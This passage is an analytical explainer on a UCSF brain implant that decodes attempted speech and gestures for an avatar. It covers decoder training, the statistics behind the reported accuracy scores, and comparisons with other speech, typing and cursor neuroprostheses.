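Because the signals don't add, subtracting 3 whenever the speech decoder detects speech doesn't fix this. Speech alone then correctly comes out at 0, but when the person attempts speech and a gesture together, the result is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. This is below the threshold, so the decoder misses the gesture.

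With examples of all four conditions, the decoder can learn a threshold of 3.5, which gets every case right.

| What the person attempts | Reading | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 2, after subtracting 3 for speech | Threshold of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Rest | Rest | Rest |
| Gesture | 4 | Gesture | Gesture | Gesture |
| Speech | 3 | Gesture (wrong) | Rest | Rest |
| Both | 4.5 | Gesture | Rest (wrong) | Gesture |

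In this example, the decoder arrives at 3.5 mainly because the trials of speech alone show that a reading of 3 can occur without a gesture. A decoder trained only on rest, gesture alone and speech alone would also arrive at 3.5. The concurrent trials become more useful when the readings are noisy and the decoder can use other electrodes.

Suppose the readings vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 3.5 is one standard deviation from the average readings for speech alone and gesture alone, so the decoder gets about 16 percent of the trials in each condition wrong. It also misses about 2 percent of gestures made during speech. If the four conditions are equally common, the average error rate is about 8.5 percent.

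If a second electrode responds only to speech and reliably shows when the person is speaking, the decoder can use a threshold of 2 when there is no speech and 3.75, halfway between 3 and 4.5, when there is. The average error rate then falls to about 3.3 percent. The team needs concurrent trials to find the 3.75 threshold, because only they show that speech and a gesture together give a reading of 4.5, not 7. A neural network that uses 253 electrodes can learn many such adjustments if the training data contain the cases it needs.

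### What the comparisons found

*Simultaneous Real Time Monitoring of Multiple Cortical Systems*, an earlier study of ECoG recordings, aimed to decode several brain systems at once and measure this kind of interference, where activity in one system affects the decoding of another. It covered unrelated systems, but speech and gestures overlap in the cortex, so they are probably a harder case.

The UCSF team compared decoders trained on different data. NIH reports that concurrent training helped with mixed attempts. Science and Technology Daily reports that training the system on speech and gesture data together improved its performance and reduced errors. The training set probably pooled isolated and concurrent trials, although the newspaper's wording could also describe concurrent trials alone. The newspaper doesn't specify which errors became less common, but they were most likely false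 activations, since a broader set of rest examples should reduce those.

These results measure different things, since a decoder could do very well on concurrent attempts and badly on everything else. In the example with one electrode, suppose the team trained the gesture decoder only on rest and concurrent trials. The threshold would be 2.25, halfway between 0 and 4.5. The decoder would detect every gesture made during speech, but it would also report a gesture whenever the person spoke without gesturing. Someone using the system at home would presumably spend much of the day speaking without gesturing, or doing neither. The result for pooled training, if that is what the newspaper means, therefore matters more for everyday use.

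Neither account gives the size of the improvement. The extra recording sessions would be essential if accuracy rose from 50 to 90 percent, but hardly justified if it rose from 70 to 72 percent. The accuracies from the avatar tests don't show the size of the improvement either, because the reports give no matching figures for decoders trained in another way.

It would also be important to know how much training data each decoder had, because more data of any kind usually helps. In the 2023 study, error rates in an offline analysis fell steadily as the team added data over 13 days, up to 9,506 sentences. If the UCSF team simply added concurrent trials to an existing set of isolated ones, the pooled decoder might have done better partly because it had more examples. A fair comparison would use the same number of trials in each training set. The recording dates should match too, because brain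 signals change somewhat from day to day, and a decoder has an advantage if it was trained on data from the same session as the test.

The team could use stored recordings to train three decoders, one on isolated trials, one on concurrent trials and one on an equal mixture, and test each on speech alone, gestures alone, both together and rest. The tests on speech alone and rest would show how often each decoder produces a gesture that nobody attempted. The decoder trained on the mixture might do slightly worse than the concurrent one when speech and gestures are attempted together, because it has fewer examples of this, but much better on the other tests.

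The result for concurrent training is believable even without the figures, because it fits the team's recordings. It is also plausible that pooled training helps, but the only evidence for this is one ambiguous sentence in a newspaper.

### The growing number of combinations

The number of conditions to record for concurrent training grows quickly with the repertoire. With *P* phrases and *G* gestures, recording every action separately, plus rest, takes *P* + *G* + 1 conditions. Recording every pair as well brings the total to (*P* + 1) × (*G* + 1). For ten phrases and ten gestures, that is 21 conditions without the pairs and 121 with them. For the participant with only four gestures, the totals would be 15 and 55. Adding a third channel with five facial expressions would raise the 121 to 726.

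The 2023 study gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Its classifier for code words and finger movements was trained on 1,196 trials, or about 40 for each of its 30 options, and identified the code words with 96.8 percent accuracy. If each pair of a phrase and a gesture also needs 40 trials, and each trial takes eight seconds, the length of the sentence windows, the 100 pairs would take about nine hours of recording, not counting breaks. That is manageable for a participant who contributes an hour or two of data a day.

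Recording every combination of sentence and gesture would not be manageable for a useful vocabulary. The same study used a set of 529 everyday sentences, modeled on those that come with commercial communication devices. Combining each sentence with ten gestures makes 5,290 pairs, which would take about 470 hours to record. At the 2023 pace of 1.6 hours of data a day, the participant would need almost 300 days. For someone with ALS, that could be a large part of the time they can use the device.

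The team may not need 40 trials of every pair. When a participant attempts "hello" with a wave, the speech decoder gets an example of "hello" and the gesture decoder an example of a wave. If the speech decoder can learn to recognize "hello" whatever the arm is doing, it needs only 40 examples of "hello", spread across different gestures. Ten phrases and ten gestures would then take 400 concurrent trials, four of each pair, or a little under an hour. The 529 sentences would still take about 47 hours, a tenth of the time needed for 40 trials of every pair.

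A team could reduce the number further by starting from a decoder that already works. In 2023, the lab initialized its classifier for code words and finger movements with weights from an earlier participant, and replaced only the first and last layers before training it on Bravo-3's data. It then used that classifier as the starting point for one that recognized facial expressions. Similarly, a team could train a decoder on many isolated trials and then adjust it with a small number of concurrent ones. It could also add isolated recordings together to make artificial concurrent trials. These would be inaccurate to the extent that real signals don't add, but they might be a better starting point than isolated trials alone, and training on real concurrent trials could correct the resulting errors.

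Decoding speech sounds would also help, because all English sentences use the same few dozen sounds. The participant could attempt varied sentences with each gesture until the recordings covered every sound many times. In the 2023 study, the decoder got about three-quarters of the words right in the main real-time text test, even though none of the 249 test sentences had appeared in the training data. The study does not show whether the decoder would have worked for sentences and gestures together.

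### Pairs outside the training data

All of these savings depend on a decoder handling combinations it has never been trained on. Experiments can check this by leaving some pairs out of training and then testing the decoder on them.

Ten phrases and ten gestures make 100 pairs. The team could leave out ten pairs, with each phrase and each gesture appearing once among them, and train the decoder on the other 90. The training data would then include every phrase and every gesture, but not those ten combinations. By repeating this ten times, leaving out a different ten each time, the team could test every pair as a new one. The right comparison is a decoder trained on the same amount of data, including the pairs being tested. If that decoder gets both the phrase and the gesture right in 90 percent of trials, and the decoder tested on new pairs does so in 88 percent, the decoders have learned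 to recognize phrases and gestures in any combination. A fall to 60 percent would suggest that they had partly memorized the pairs.

The choice of training pairs also matters. People tend to wave when they say hello. If "hello" always comes with a wave in training, the speech decoder may begin to use activity in the arm area to detect "hello." Its accuracy would be excellent on tests with the same pairs, but it would fail when the user waved and said something else. These errors would be recognizable because the decoder would keep outputting the phrase that usually goes with the gesture.

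A harder test would be to leave one gesture out of all the concurrent training trials, so that the decoder learns it only from isolated ones. If the decoder could still recognize that gesture during speech, users could add a new gesture by practicing it on its own, however many phrases they already had. This would be the most valuable result for extending the system, but it is also the least certain, since the advantage of concurrent training suggests that isolated examples lack some useful information.

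The decoders also need to be tested on phrases and gestures that start at different times. A prompt to attempt both together probably makes them start at nearly the same moment. Outside the laboratory, a person might raise a hand before speaking or shrug at the end of a sentence, which would change how the two signals overlap. The researchers could vary the delay between the two attempts and check whether the decoders stay accurate at delays that were not in the training data.

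NIH and the press reports don't mention tests on new pairs or new timings. With so few phrases and gestures, the team could have recorded every combination, so good results on those combinations could come from either flexible decoders or memorized pairs. Science and Technology Daily reports that the researchers want to test larger sets of words and gestures in more participants before the technology comes into use. Recording every pair will be much harder with larger sets, so the team will have to find out how well the decoders generalize.

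## Real-time tests with the avatar

Two of the three participants later used the decoders in live avatar sessions. The decoders processed brain activity as the electrodes recorded it, and the participant saw the result. In an offline test, researchers can run a decoder on the same stored recordings as often as they like, and the participant never sees the output. Live decoding is harder because each attempt can be decoded only once, but live testing may be easier for participants, who can adjust after seeing a mistake.

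### A session

According to Кузнецова–Фантони, the team asked the participants to make a particular gesture, answer a line of dialogue, or do both at once.

Suppose the prompt is "How are you today?" and one of the ten phrases is "I'm fine." (The press accounts don't list the actual prompts or phrases.) The participant tries to say "I'm fine" and give a thumbs-up. A few seconds later, the words appear at the bottom of the screen and the avatar raises its thumb, which makes the answer more cheerful than the same words with a shrug.

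NIH mentions a hand wave and a thumbs-up among the gestures. Vazquez gives shrugging, raising a fist and nodding as examples of movements the implant could pick up. Two of the three participants could move their heads well enough to communicate that way. If either of them nodded to make the avatar nod, the decoder may have used feedback from a real movement, and anyone in the room could have seen the nod without the avatar.

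Vazquez describes three blocks of topics for the conversation task, so each block probably had prompts on one subject. To score the replies, the researchers had to know what the participant meant to say. It isn't clear whether the prompt specified the reply or the participant chose it. A specified reply would have been easy to score, but the task would have been closer to reading aloud than to conversation. If the participant chose the reply, the researchers needed another way to confirm it, such as the participant's usual communication aid. Choosing a reply could also affect the results, since thinking up something to say takes effort. T5, the man who moved a cursor while talking, slowed down when he had to make up a story.

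It is also unclear whether the decoders ran continuously or only for a few seconds after each prompt. A decoder that runs only when the participant has something to say has few chances to move the avatar unintentionally. High accuracy under those conditions would not show how often the avatar would wave or shrug by mistake while the participant listened for an hour.

### Text, delay and movement

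The system produced text, and none of the accounts mentions a voice, so the other person has to read each reply from the screen. The lab could have added a voice without changing the implant. In 2023, Metzger and colleagues used activity from a single array to produce text, synthetic speech and a moving face. With ten fixed phrases, a voice wouldn't need more decoding, because a text-to-speech program could read out whichever phrase the decoder picked.

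24 Канал puts the response time at a few seconds. The test can still be called "real-time," which only means that the system decodes the signals as they come in. But the article doesn't specify when the measurement starts. A few seconds would be quite fast if counted from the prompt, since that would include the time the participant took to read it and make the attempt. If the count starts when the attempt ends, the delay would be an awkward pause, because people in conversation usually answer each other in well under a second.

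The 2023 decoders processed each time window backward as well as forward, so they couldn't finish decoding a window until it ended. If the new decoders work the same way, much of the delay comes from that wait, and a faster computer would hardly shorten it.

The delay between the speech and gesture outputs matters too. A thumbs-up that arrives two seconds after "I'm fine" could look like a response to whatever the other person said next. The software could hold back the faster output until the slower one is ready, but then every message would take as long as the slower output. The public accounts don't describe how the team handled this.

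The avatar almost certainly played stored animations. The gesture decoder picks one option from a short list, and a result such as "wave" doesn't specify how high or how fast the participant tried to move the hand. The simplest way to supply those details is a ready-made animation for each gesture. The decoder for the 2023 talking face instead produced a sequence of articulatory gestures, the small movements of the lips, tongue and jaw that make up speech, so the face could form sentences that nobody had animated in advance.

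Stored animations look clean even when the brain signals are noisy, and they work well for gestures with a fixed meaning, such as a thumbs-up. But the user can't give a half-hearted shrug or wave harder to a friend across the room. The new avatar has a whole body, but the user probably has less control over its movements than Bravo-3 had over the earlier avatar's face.

Participants chose the avatar's face, clothes and surroundings, according to 24 Канал. These choices have no obvious effect on decoding, and the accounts don't mention any test of whether users, or the people talking to them, preferred a personalized avatar to a standard one.

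### The scores

Кузнецова–Фантони gives separate figures for speech and gestures:

| Participant | Phrases correct | Gestures correct |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 100% | 100% |
| Lower-scoring | 75% | 85% |

24 Канал also reports 100 percent for one participant and 75 percent for the other, but does not specify that the 75 percent refers to speech.

The higher-scoring participant may not have been correct on every trial. Science and Technology Daily reports that this participant's *median* accuracy over the three conversation blocks was 100 percent for both speech and gestures, where Vazquez's Spanish article has "precisión media" (average accuracy). An average of 100 percent would require every trial to be correct, but a median of 100 percent requires only two perfect blocks out of three. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 70 percent have a median of 100 and an average of 90.

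The reported figures are probably medians. A journalist could easily turn the English "median" into the Spanish "media," which means "mean," and a team that had decoded every trial correctly would probably have said so more directly. If there were mistakes, they could have fallen in different blocks for speech and gestures. For example, if speech scored 100, 100 and 80 percent while gestures scored 80, 100 and 100, both medians would be 100, but only the middle block would be free of mistakes.

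It is also unclear which participant had ten gestures and which had four. RT en Español doesn't match either set to a score, and 24 Канал mentions only the set of ten.

The number of gestures matters because a smaller set is easier to decode, as the experiment with 48 hand gestures showed. The higher score is impressive for a surface array if that participant had ten gestures, but much less so if there were only four. In that case, the other participant's 85 percent on ten gestures might be the better result. The team might also have chosen the four gestures because the decoder already separated them well, and then the score would be a poor guide to how well it decodes others.

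24 Канал reports that the specialists continued to improve the algorithms and remove decoding errors, but doesn't specify whether these scores came before or after those changes. If the team adjusted the decoders between blocks and reported the later results, the scores would reflect performance after tuning, which may be better than a user would get on an ordinary day.

### Chance and the rest class

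Guessing at random would be right 10 percent of the time with ten phrases and 25 percent of the time with four gestures. Adding a rest class lowers these figures to about 9 percent (1 in 11) and 20 percent (1 in 5). All the reported scores are far above these levels.

But random guessing may be too easy a standard if rest was often the correct answer. Suppose 20 trials have speech alone, 20 have a gesture alone and 20 have both. The speech decoder should output "rest" in the 20 trials with a gesture alone, so a decoder that always outputs "rest" would be right a third of the time.

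Rest trials can also inflate the score of a working decoder. In the same session, a speech decoder with 75 percent accuracy gets 45 of the 60 trials right. If it correctly outputs "rest" in all 20 trials without speech, it has identified only 25 of the 40 phrases, or 62.5 percent. It is unclear from the accounts whether the reported scores include rest trials. Separate figures for phrases, gestures and rest would avoid the problem.

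Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though some are worse for the user. If the decoder misses an attempted phrase and outputs "rest," nothing appears and the user can try again. If it picks the wrong phrase, the user seems to have said something they didn't mean. The avatar might also nod while the text reads "No." A speech decoder with 75 percent accuracy would be tolerable if most of its errors were misses, but much more frustrating if most were wrong phrases.

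### How many trials

None of the accounts gives the number of trials, but the lower-scoring participant's results suggest a minimum. If the 75 and 85 percent are simple proportions from the same set of trials, there were at least 20, the smallest number that can produce both percentages. With 20 trials, the participant would have got 15 phrases and 17 gestures right. The true number could easily be 40 or 60, and this reasoning doesn't hold if the figures are averages over blocks of different sizes.

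With 20 trials each, the difference between 75 percent for speech and 85 percent for gestures would be two trials. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, would be about 51 to 91 percent for speech and about 62 to 97 percent for gestures. These ranges overlap so much that the scores would be no evidence that gestures were easier to decode. Even with 60 trials, the range for speech would be roughly 62 to 85 percent.

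A perfect score is uncertain too. Suppose a participant gets 30 out of 30. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of 30 correct trials in a row would be

(1 − *e*)^30

With a true error rate of 10 percent, this comes to about 4 percent, so a run of 30 would be unusual but not extraordinary. The conventional cutoff is 5 percent, which corresponds to an error rate of about 9.5 percent. The same calculation for other numbers of trials gives the following limits:

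| Trials, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a decoder makes no errors in a test, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 attempts without an error. At one attempt every ten seconds, that takes 50 minutes, which is feasible but tiring for someone who has to make a real effort each time.

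These calculations assume that each trial is independent of the others, but real trials usually aren't. A participant may be alert in one block and tired in the next, or the signals may be clearer on some days. Sixty trials from one afternoon are therefore weaker evidence than 60 spread over several weeks. The accounts don't give the dates of the three blocks.

A decoder guessing among ten phrases would almost never get 15 out of 20 right, so even the lower score is strong evidence that the array picked up information about the intended phrase. Because the test was small, it is much weaker evidence about how often the system would fail in use. With only two participants, the difference between their scores could come from their diagnoses, their experience, the position of the electrodes, the number of gestures or luck.

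### Getting both right

A message with a phrase and a gesture is only fully correct if both decoders are. For the lower-scoring participant, if errors in speech and gestures are independent, the chance of this is

0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64

So about one message in three would contain a mistake. The participant would need an average of about 1.6 attempts to get both parts of a message right.

The errors may not be independent. When a participant's attention lapses, both decoders are likely to fail together. If every gesture error fell in a trial where the phrase was also wrong, both would be right 75 percent of the time. If speech and gestures compete in the brain, a strong attempt at one may weaken the signal for the other, and the errors would then tend to fall in different trials. If the errors never coincided, both would be right only 60 percent of the time. The true figure must lie between 60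 and 75 percent if both scores come from the same trials, so assuming independence doesn't change the estimate very much. Where the figure falls in that range would interest the researchers more than the user, because it would hint at whether the two signals compete.

### What the gestures add

Researchers often measure the information in a choice in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the chosen option. For *N* equally likely options, this is log₂ *N*. A choice among ten phrases carries 3.3 bits. Ten phrases and ten gestures make 100 combinations, or 6.6 bits, so adding the gestures doubles the information in each message. With four gestures, there are 40 combinations, or 5.3 bits.

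Mistakes reduce these figures. A standard formula in BCI research estimates how much information remains when a decoder is right with probability *P*:

bits = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

The calculation of bits per selection assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. For the lower-scoring participant's speech, with ten phrases and 75 percent accuracy, the result is 1.7 bits, about half of the 3.3 bits that perfect accuracy would give. Gestures, decoded with 85 percent accuracy, add 2.2 bits if the test used ten of them and 1.2 bits if it used four.

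| Participant | Phrases alone | With four gestures | With ten gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring (100% and 100%) | 3.3 bits | 5.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Lower-scoring (75% and 85%) | 1.7 bits | 2.9 bits | 4.0 bits |

Even with frequent errors, the gestures could add a lot of information. With ten gestures, the lower-scoring participant would get more from the gestures than from the speech.

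In practice the gain would be smaller, because gestures and words often go together. If people nearly always wave when they say hello, the wave adds little information. Some of the 100 combinations would also make no sense to use. A gesture adds most when it changes how the other person should take the words, as a shrug does with "I'm fine." A redundant gesture can still be useful. If the decoder picks the wrong phrase, a correct wave may help the other person realize that the user meant hello.

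The totals are also small compared with open-ended speech. Bravo-1 used a 50-word vocabulary with his first implant, and one word from a vocabulary of that size carries up to 5.6 bits. A phrase with a gesture therefore carries only about as much information as one word chosen freely from such a vocabulary.

A user could produce any of the same 100 messages with an eye tracker by making two selections, one from a list of phrases and one from a list of gestures. The user would have to look away from the other person, but each selection could be quick and reliable. The public accounts don't mention a comparison with eye tracking or with the participants' own communication aids, so the avatar tests can't establish that the implant is faster or more accurate than either for these 100 messages.

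### The comparison with 74.4 percent

Кузнецова–Фантони presents the new scores as an improvement in accuracy over 74.4 percent in "previous work," but doesn't identify that work or explain what the figure measured. The figure almost certainly comes from the lab's 2021 study of Bravo-1, which N + 1 had covered and which the article mentions earlier. That study reported a median word error rate of 25.6 percent for sentences made from the 50-word vocabulary, and 100 − 25.6 = 74.4.

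If so, the comparison is misleading. The word error rate counts the wrong, missing and added words in a sentence, so a five-word sentence with one wrong word still counts as 80 percent correct. In the new study, the decoder picked a whole phrase from a list of ten, and the phrase was either right or wrong. A random guess is right 10 percent of the time with ten phrases and 2 percent of the time with 50 words.

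The older task was also harder because every word in a sentence is another chance for error. If each word has a 74.4 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a five-word sentence is entirely right only about 23 percent of the time. A language model can improve on this by correcting unlikely word sequences, but the calculation shows how different the two measures are. The lower-scoring participant's 75 percent is therefore not a slight improvement on 74.4 percent, and the other's 100 percent does not mean that the lab has eliminated the errors of its earlier system. For the same reason, neither score should be compared with large-vocabulary results such as the one in The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

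A more useful comparison would keep the participant, the phrases and the decoder the same, and change only whether the participant also attempted a gesture. NIH's release raises the possibility that attempting both at once makes speech worse. An overall score of 75 percent could mean that the decoder identified 75 percent of the phrases with or without a gesture, or that it identified 90 percent in trials with speech alone and only 60 percent in trials with both. Gesturing would have no effect on accuracy in the first case and would reduce it sharply in the second. The team should be able to tell these cases apart, since the participants did both kinds of task, but the press accounts give only one figure for each participant's speech.

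## Laboratory trials of other speech implants

The 2026 study's repertoire of ten phrases is small. Chang's group had decoded open-ended sentences from Bravo-3 three years earlier, and a team at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) has since done so in another participant with far fewer errors. The gestures are the new part of the 2026 study, so its importance depends on how well speech implants already worked without them and whether anyone had combined speech with another kind of movement before.

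### From 50 words to a talking face

UCSF's first two speech systems for people with paralysis, both tested with Bravo-1, were the 50-word decoder of 2021 and the code-word speller of 2022, described in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*. Spelling allowed a much larger vocabulary, but the user had to attempt several code words to spell each word. Metzger and colleagues report that their 2023 system was at least four times as fast as these and other earlier BCIs, which means that neither reached 20 words a minute.

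In the main test of the 2023 system, Bravo-3 silently tried to say new sentences from a vocabulary of 1,024 common words. The system produced text at a median of 78 words a minute, with a median word error rate of 25.5 percent. When the team reran the test offline with a vocabulary of more than 39,000 words, the error rate rose only to 27.6 percent.

About 45 percent of the sentences had no errors. Some errors in the rest were harmless, such as a missing "very" in "Did you know him very well." Others destroyed the meaning, as when "How is your cold" became "Your old."

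The team also turned the same kind of brain activity into a synthetic voice, which was harder to understand than the text. Volunteers who transcribed the voice got 8 percent of the words wrong when the sentences came from a fixed list of 50, and 54 percent wrong with the 1,024-word vocabulary. A language model improved the text by favoring likely word sequences, and the lack of one probably made the voice harder to understand.

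In the real-time tests, animation software made for games and films moved the talking face to match the decoded voice. Offline, a decoder translated brain activity directly into facial movements. Volunteers then watched silent videos of that face and chose which of two sentences it was saying. They were right 74 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the set of sentences, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

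An avatar whose face moves only with speech can't smile when its user is silent, so the team also recorded Bravo-3 attempting expressions. She tried to look happy, sad or surprised, each at low, medium or high intensity. An offline classifier identified which of the nine combinations she was attempting 74 percent of the time. When the team counted only high-intensity attempts, the classifier identified the emotion 97 percent of the time. In separate demonstrations, she made the avatar show the high-intensity expressions.

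These expressions are the closest forerunner of the 2026 gestures. She made them on their own, however, and not while attempting a sentence.

### Shortening the delay

The 2023 voice took about eight seconds to produce a sentence, according to Marni Ellery, writing for the University of California. A delay that long makes it hard to interrupt, agree or make a joke. In 2025, *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, by Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, described a decoder that processes Bravo-3's brain activity in steps of 80 milliseconds and produces sound before she finishes the sentence. Brosler, who later led the gesture study, was one of the researchers.

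Bravo-3 can't make speech sounds, so the team had no audio of her attempts to use as a training target. They generated the target audio with a text-to-speech program and used a recording from before her stroke to make it sound like her. Ellery reports that the first sound now came within a second of the brain signal marking the start of an attempt, with no loss of accuracy compared with the slower method. The decoder also worked on 26 code words that were not in its training vocabulary, which suggests that it had learned sounds and not just whole words. Bravo-3 told the researchers that she felt more in control of the streaming voice.

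The UC Davis group reported a faster synthetic voice the same year, in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025). A later review, *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, gives the system's delay as less than 10 milliseconds. That figure probably covers only the processing, whereas the one-second figure is measured from the first sign of an attempt to speak, so the difference in delay between the two systems may be smaller than it looks.

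The Davis voice also reproduced some of the user's intended speaking rate and prosody, the melody and stress of speech. These can convey some of the same meaning as gestures, making "I'm fine" sound cheerful or resigned without a thumbs-up or a shrug. According to the same review, the system stayed quiet when the user coughed or other people talked nearby.

The delay of a few seconds reported for the avatar looks long compared with these results. A streaming speech decoder can produce the first sound of a word before decoding the rest, but a decoder that chooses among stored gestures has to select one, such as a wave or a raised fist, before the avatar can start moving. Streaming would therefore help less with gestures, unless the decoder followed the arm's movement continuously.

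### Needles in the speech cortex

Other groups decode speech with microelectrode arrays. By 2023, one participant with such an implant was producing text at 62 words a minute. The most accurate results since then come from T15, a man with ALS who enrolled in the BrainGate2 trial at 45. UC Davis surgeons placed four arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. He can still make sounds and move his face a little, but few people understand him. He communicated at about 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter, and typing with a head-controlled mouse was no faster.

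On the first day of use, after 30 minutes of training data, T15's decoder got 99.6 percent of words right with a 50-word vocabulary, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the group's 2024 paper. The next day the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words. After another 1.4 hours of training data, accuracy was 90.2 percent, and it later settled at 97.5 percent.

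*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 99 percent accuracy with the same vocabulary and an improved decoder. T15 reached that accuracy when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, his speed rose to about 50 words a minute and his accuracy fell to 96.5 percent.

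Both scores come from sentences that the team displayed for T15 to copy. In his own conversations over many months at home, he marked 53 percent of sentences as exactly right at the first attempt. His sentences averaged about 11 words, and about 68 percent of sentences that long would have no mistakes if each word had a 96.5 percent chance of being right and errors were independent. He marked strictly and used older decoders for much of that time, but the difference is still a reason to expect lower scores in free conversation than in prompted tests, which are the source of all the UCSF avatar scores.

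The needles in T15's implant record close to individual neurons, which probably helps explain his results. His implant has almost the same number of electrodes as Bravo-3's, yet his error rate was about a tenth of hers with a vocabulary more than 100 times as large. The amount of training data can't explain the difference, because his decoder had used about two hours of data when it reached 90 percent accuracy, and hers had used about 20 hours.

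But the two people also differ in ways that matter. Bravo-3 had been unable to speak for 18 years, while T15 could still vocalize. T15 could therefore hear and feel his attempts to speak, and they may have been more consistent. The comparison would be much stronger if several people with similar paralysis had each kind of implant.

### Imagined speech and private thought

All the systems so far depend on attempted speech. Attempting to speak is tiring for many people with paralysis, and someone who can still vocalize may make distracting noises. Imagining the words would be easier, but a decoder that responds to imagined words might also put private thoughts on the screen.

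In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied both possibilities in four people with microelectrode arrays: T15, two women known as T12 and T16, and T17, a man with ALS who could move only his eyes. Each tried to say, imagined, heard and read the same seven short words. In the parts of the motor cortex most involved in speech, the pattern for a given word was similar across these tasks, but weaker when the person only imagined, heard or read it. For T12, a simple decoder picked the right word 98 percent of the time when she tried to say it aloud and 73 percent when she imagined the mouth movements, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

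The decoder identified 92 percent of the words T16 heard, compared with 80 percent of the words she attempted aloud. This matters for the rest class because a speech decoder could mistake what other people say for the user's own words.

The researchers then decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent for the three participants who tried it. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, they were 26 percent for one participant and 54 percent for another. These rates are much higher than T15's usual rates with attempted speech, but the participants preferred imagining speech because it took less effort.

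A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined speech better than chance, so the worry that an implant could pick up private thoughts has some basis. To test whether this extends to inner speech that participants weren't told to produce, the team gave them tasks that tend to make people talk to themselves. T12 memorized a sequence of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. During the wait, her speech area carried information about the sequence, and it carried more when the team told her to memorize the sequence in words. When T15 and T16 silently counted colored shapes, a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on.

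The decoder's output was mostly gibberish when participants thought freely, for example about a favorite movie quote. A speech implant may therefore leak fragments of deliberate inner speech, such as counting or rehearsing a phone number, but nobody has shown that it can transcribe free thought.

Compared with imagining a word, attempting any word also shifted the overall activity in one direction, which the researchers call the "motor-intent" dimension. A decoder can use this shift to tell attempted from imagined speech. When the researchers removed it from the data, a decoder could still tell the words apart but more often confused an attempted word with the same word imagined. The shift was also present in T17, although he made no visible movement when either attempting or imagining speech.

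T17's result helps clear up the confusion about Bravo-6, who also has ALS and, according to one press report, only imagined the gestures. Attempted and imagined movements can differ in the brain even when they look identical from outside. But T17's recordings were of speech and used needle electrodes, so the difference may be less clear for gestures recorded from the brain's surface.

The team tested two safeguards. For a decoder of attempted speech, they added imagined sentences to the training data and labeled them as silence. In offline tests, this largely stopped the decoder from responding to imagined speech without making it worse at decoding attempted speech. The method is like giving a rest class more varied examples, and a gesture decoder could learn to ignore imagined waving in the same way.

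The team gave a decoder of imagined speech a password, a keyword the user had to imagine before the system produced any output. In real-time tests with T12, the system correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75 percent of the time, which is consistent with one mistake in 80 trials. That error rate is good for a first test but too high for a system that runs all day.

### Typing with attempted finger movements

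Typing also offers privacy, because the user doesn't have to speak. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had two people with paralyzed hands attempt to type on a standard keyboard shown on a screen. According to Mass General Brigham, each letter corresponds to a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The participant attempts the movement, a decoder estimates the letter, and a language model corrects unlikely sequences. The system needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

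The faster participant reached 110 characters a minute, or 22 words, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. That is 81 percent of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone, according to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The second participant, who had ALS and could not speak, typed 47 characters a minute, or about 9 words. That result is the better guide to what typing could do for the people UCSF hopes to help.

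The study shows how much the hand area can contribute to communication when the decoder reads fine finger movements. The UCSF gestures use this area far less efficiently, with at most ten options per attempt. Unlike typing, though, a wave can accompany speech rather than replace it.

### Speaking while moving a cursor

In 2025, the UC Davis team came close to combining speech with a hand movement. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes how T15 controlled a computer cursor with the same four arrays he used for speech. He reached his first target 40 seconds after he first tried the cursor. In later tests he clicked the correct square in a grid on 93 percent of trials, at an average of 2.9 bits a second. At that rate, it would take a little over two seconds to pick one of 100 ready-made messages from a screen, which is as many as ten phrases and ten gestures can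 make.

The researchers also tested what happened when T15 spoke and moved the cursor at the same time. At the start of each trial, he saw a target and a word. He then moved the cursor to the target by attempting to use a mouse with his right hand. On some trials, he heard a beep partway through and had to say the word while continuing to move the cursor. In control blocks, he heard the same beeps but stayed silent.

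| Condition | Median time to select the target |
|---|---|
| Beep, and he spoke | 4.51 seconds |
| No beep, in the blocks with speaking | 3.51 seconds |
| Beep, but he stayed silent | 3.49 seconds |
| No beep, in the silent blocks | 3.37 seconds |

Speaking slowed him by about a second, or roughly 30 percent. The beep itself made little difference, so distraction by the sound can't explain the delay.

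T5, whose arrays were in the hand area, had not slowed down when he spoke single words. Electrode location probably explains much of the difference, because a cursor decoder in the speech area has to detect a hand signal amid strong speech activity. The UCSF array covers both areas, so its gesture decoder may have an advantage over T15's cursor decoder.

The Davis team found that most of the information about the cursor came from one of the four arrays, while other arrays were best for speech. Yet in an offline analysis, using only the cursor array or leaving out the electrodes that responded to speech didn't restore performance. The researchers suggested that users alternate between speaking and moving the cursor, as most people do with a keyboard and mouse.

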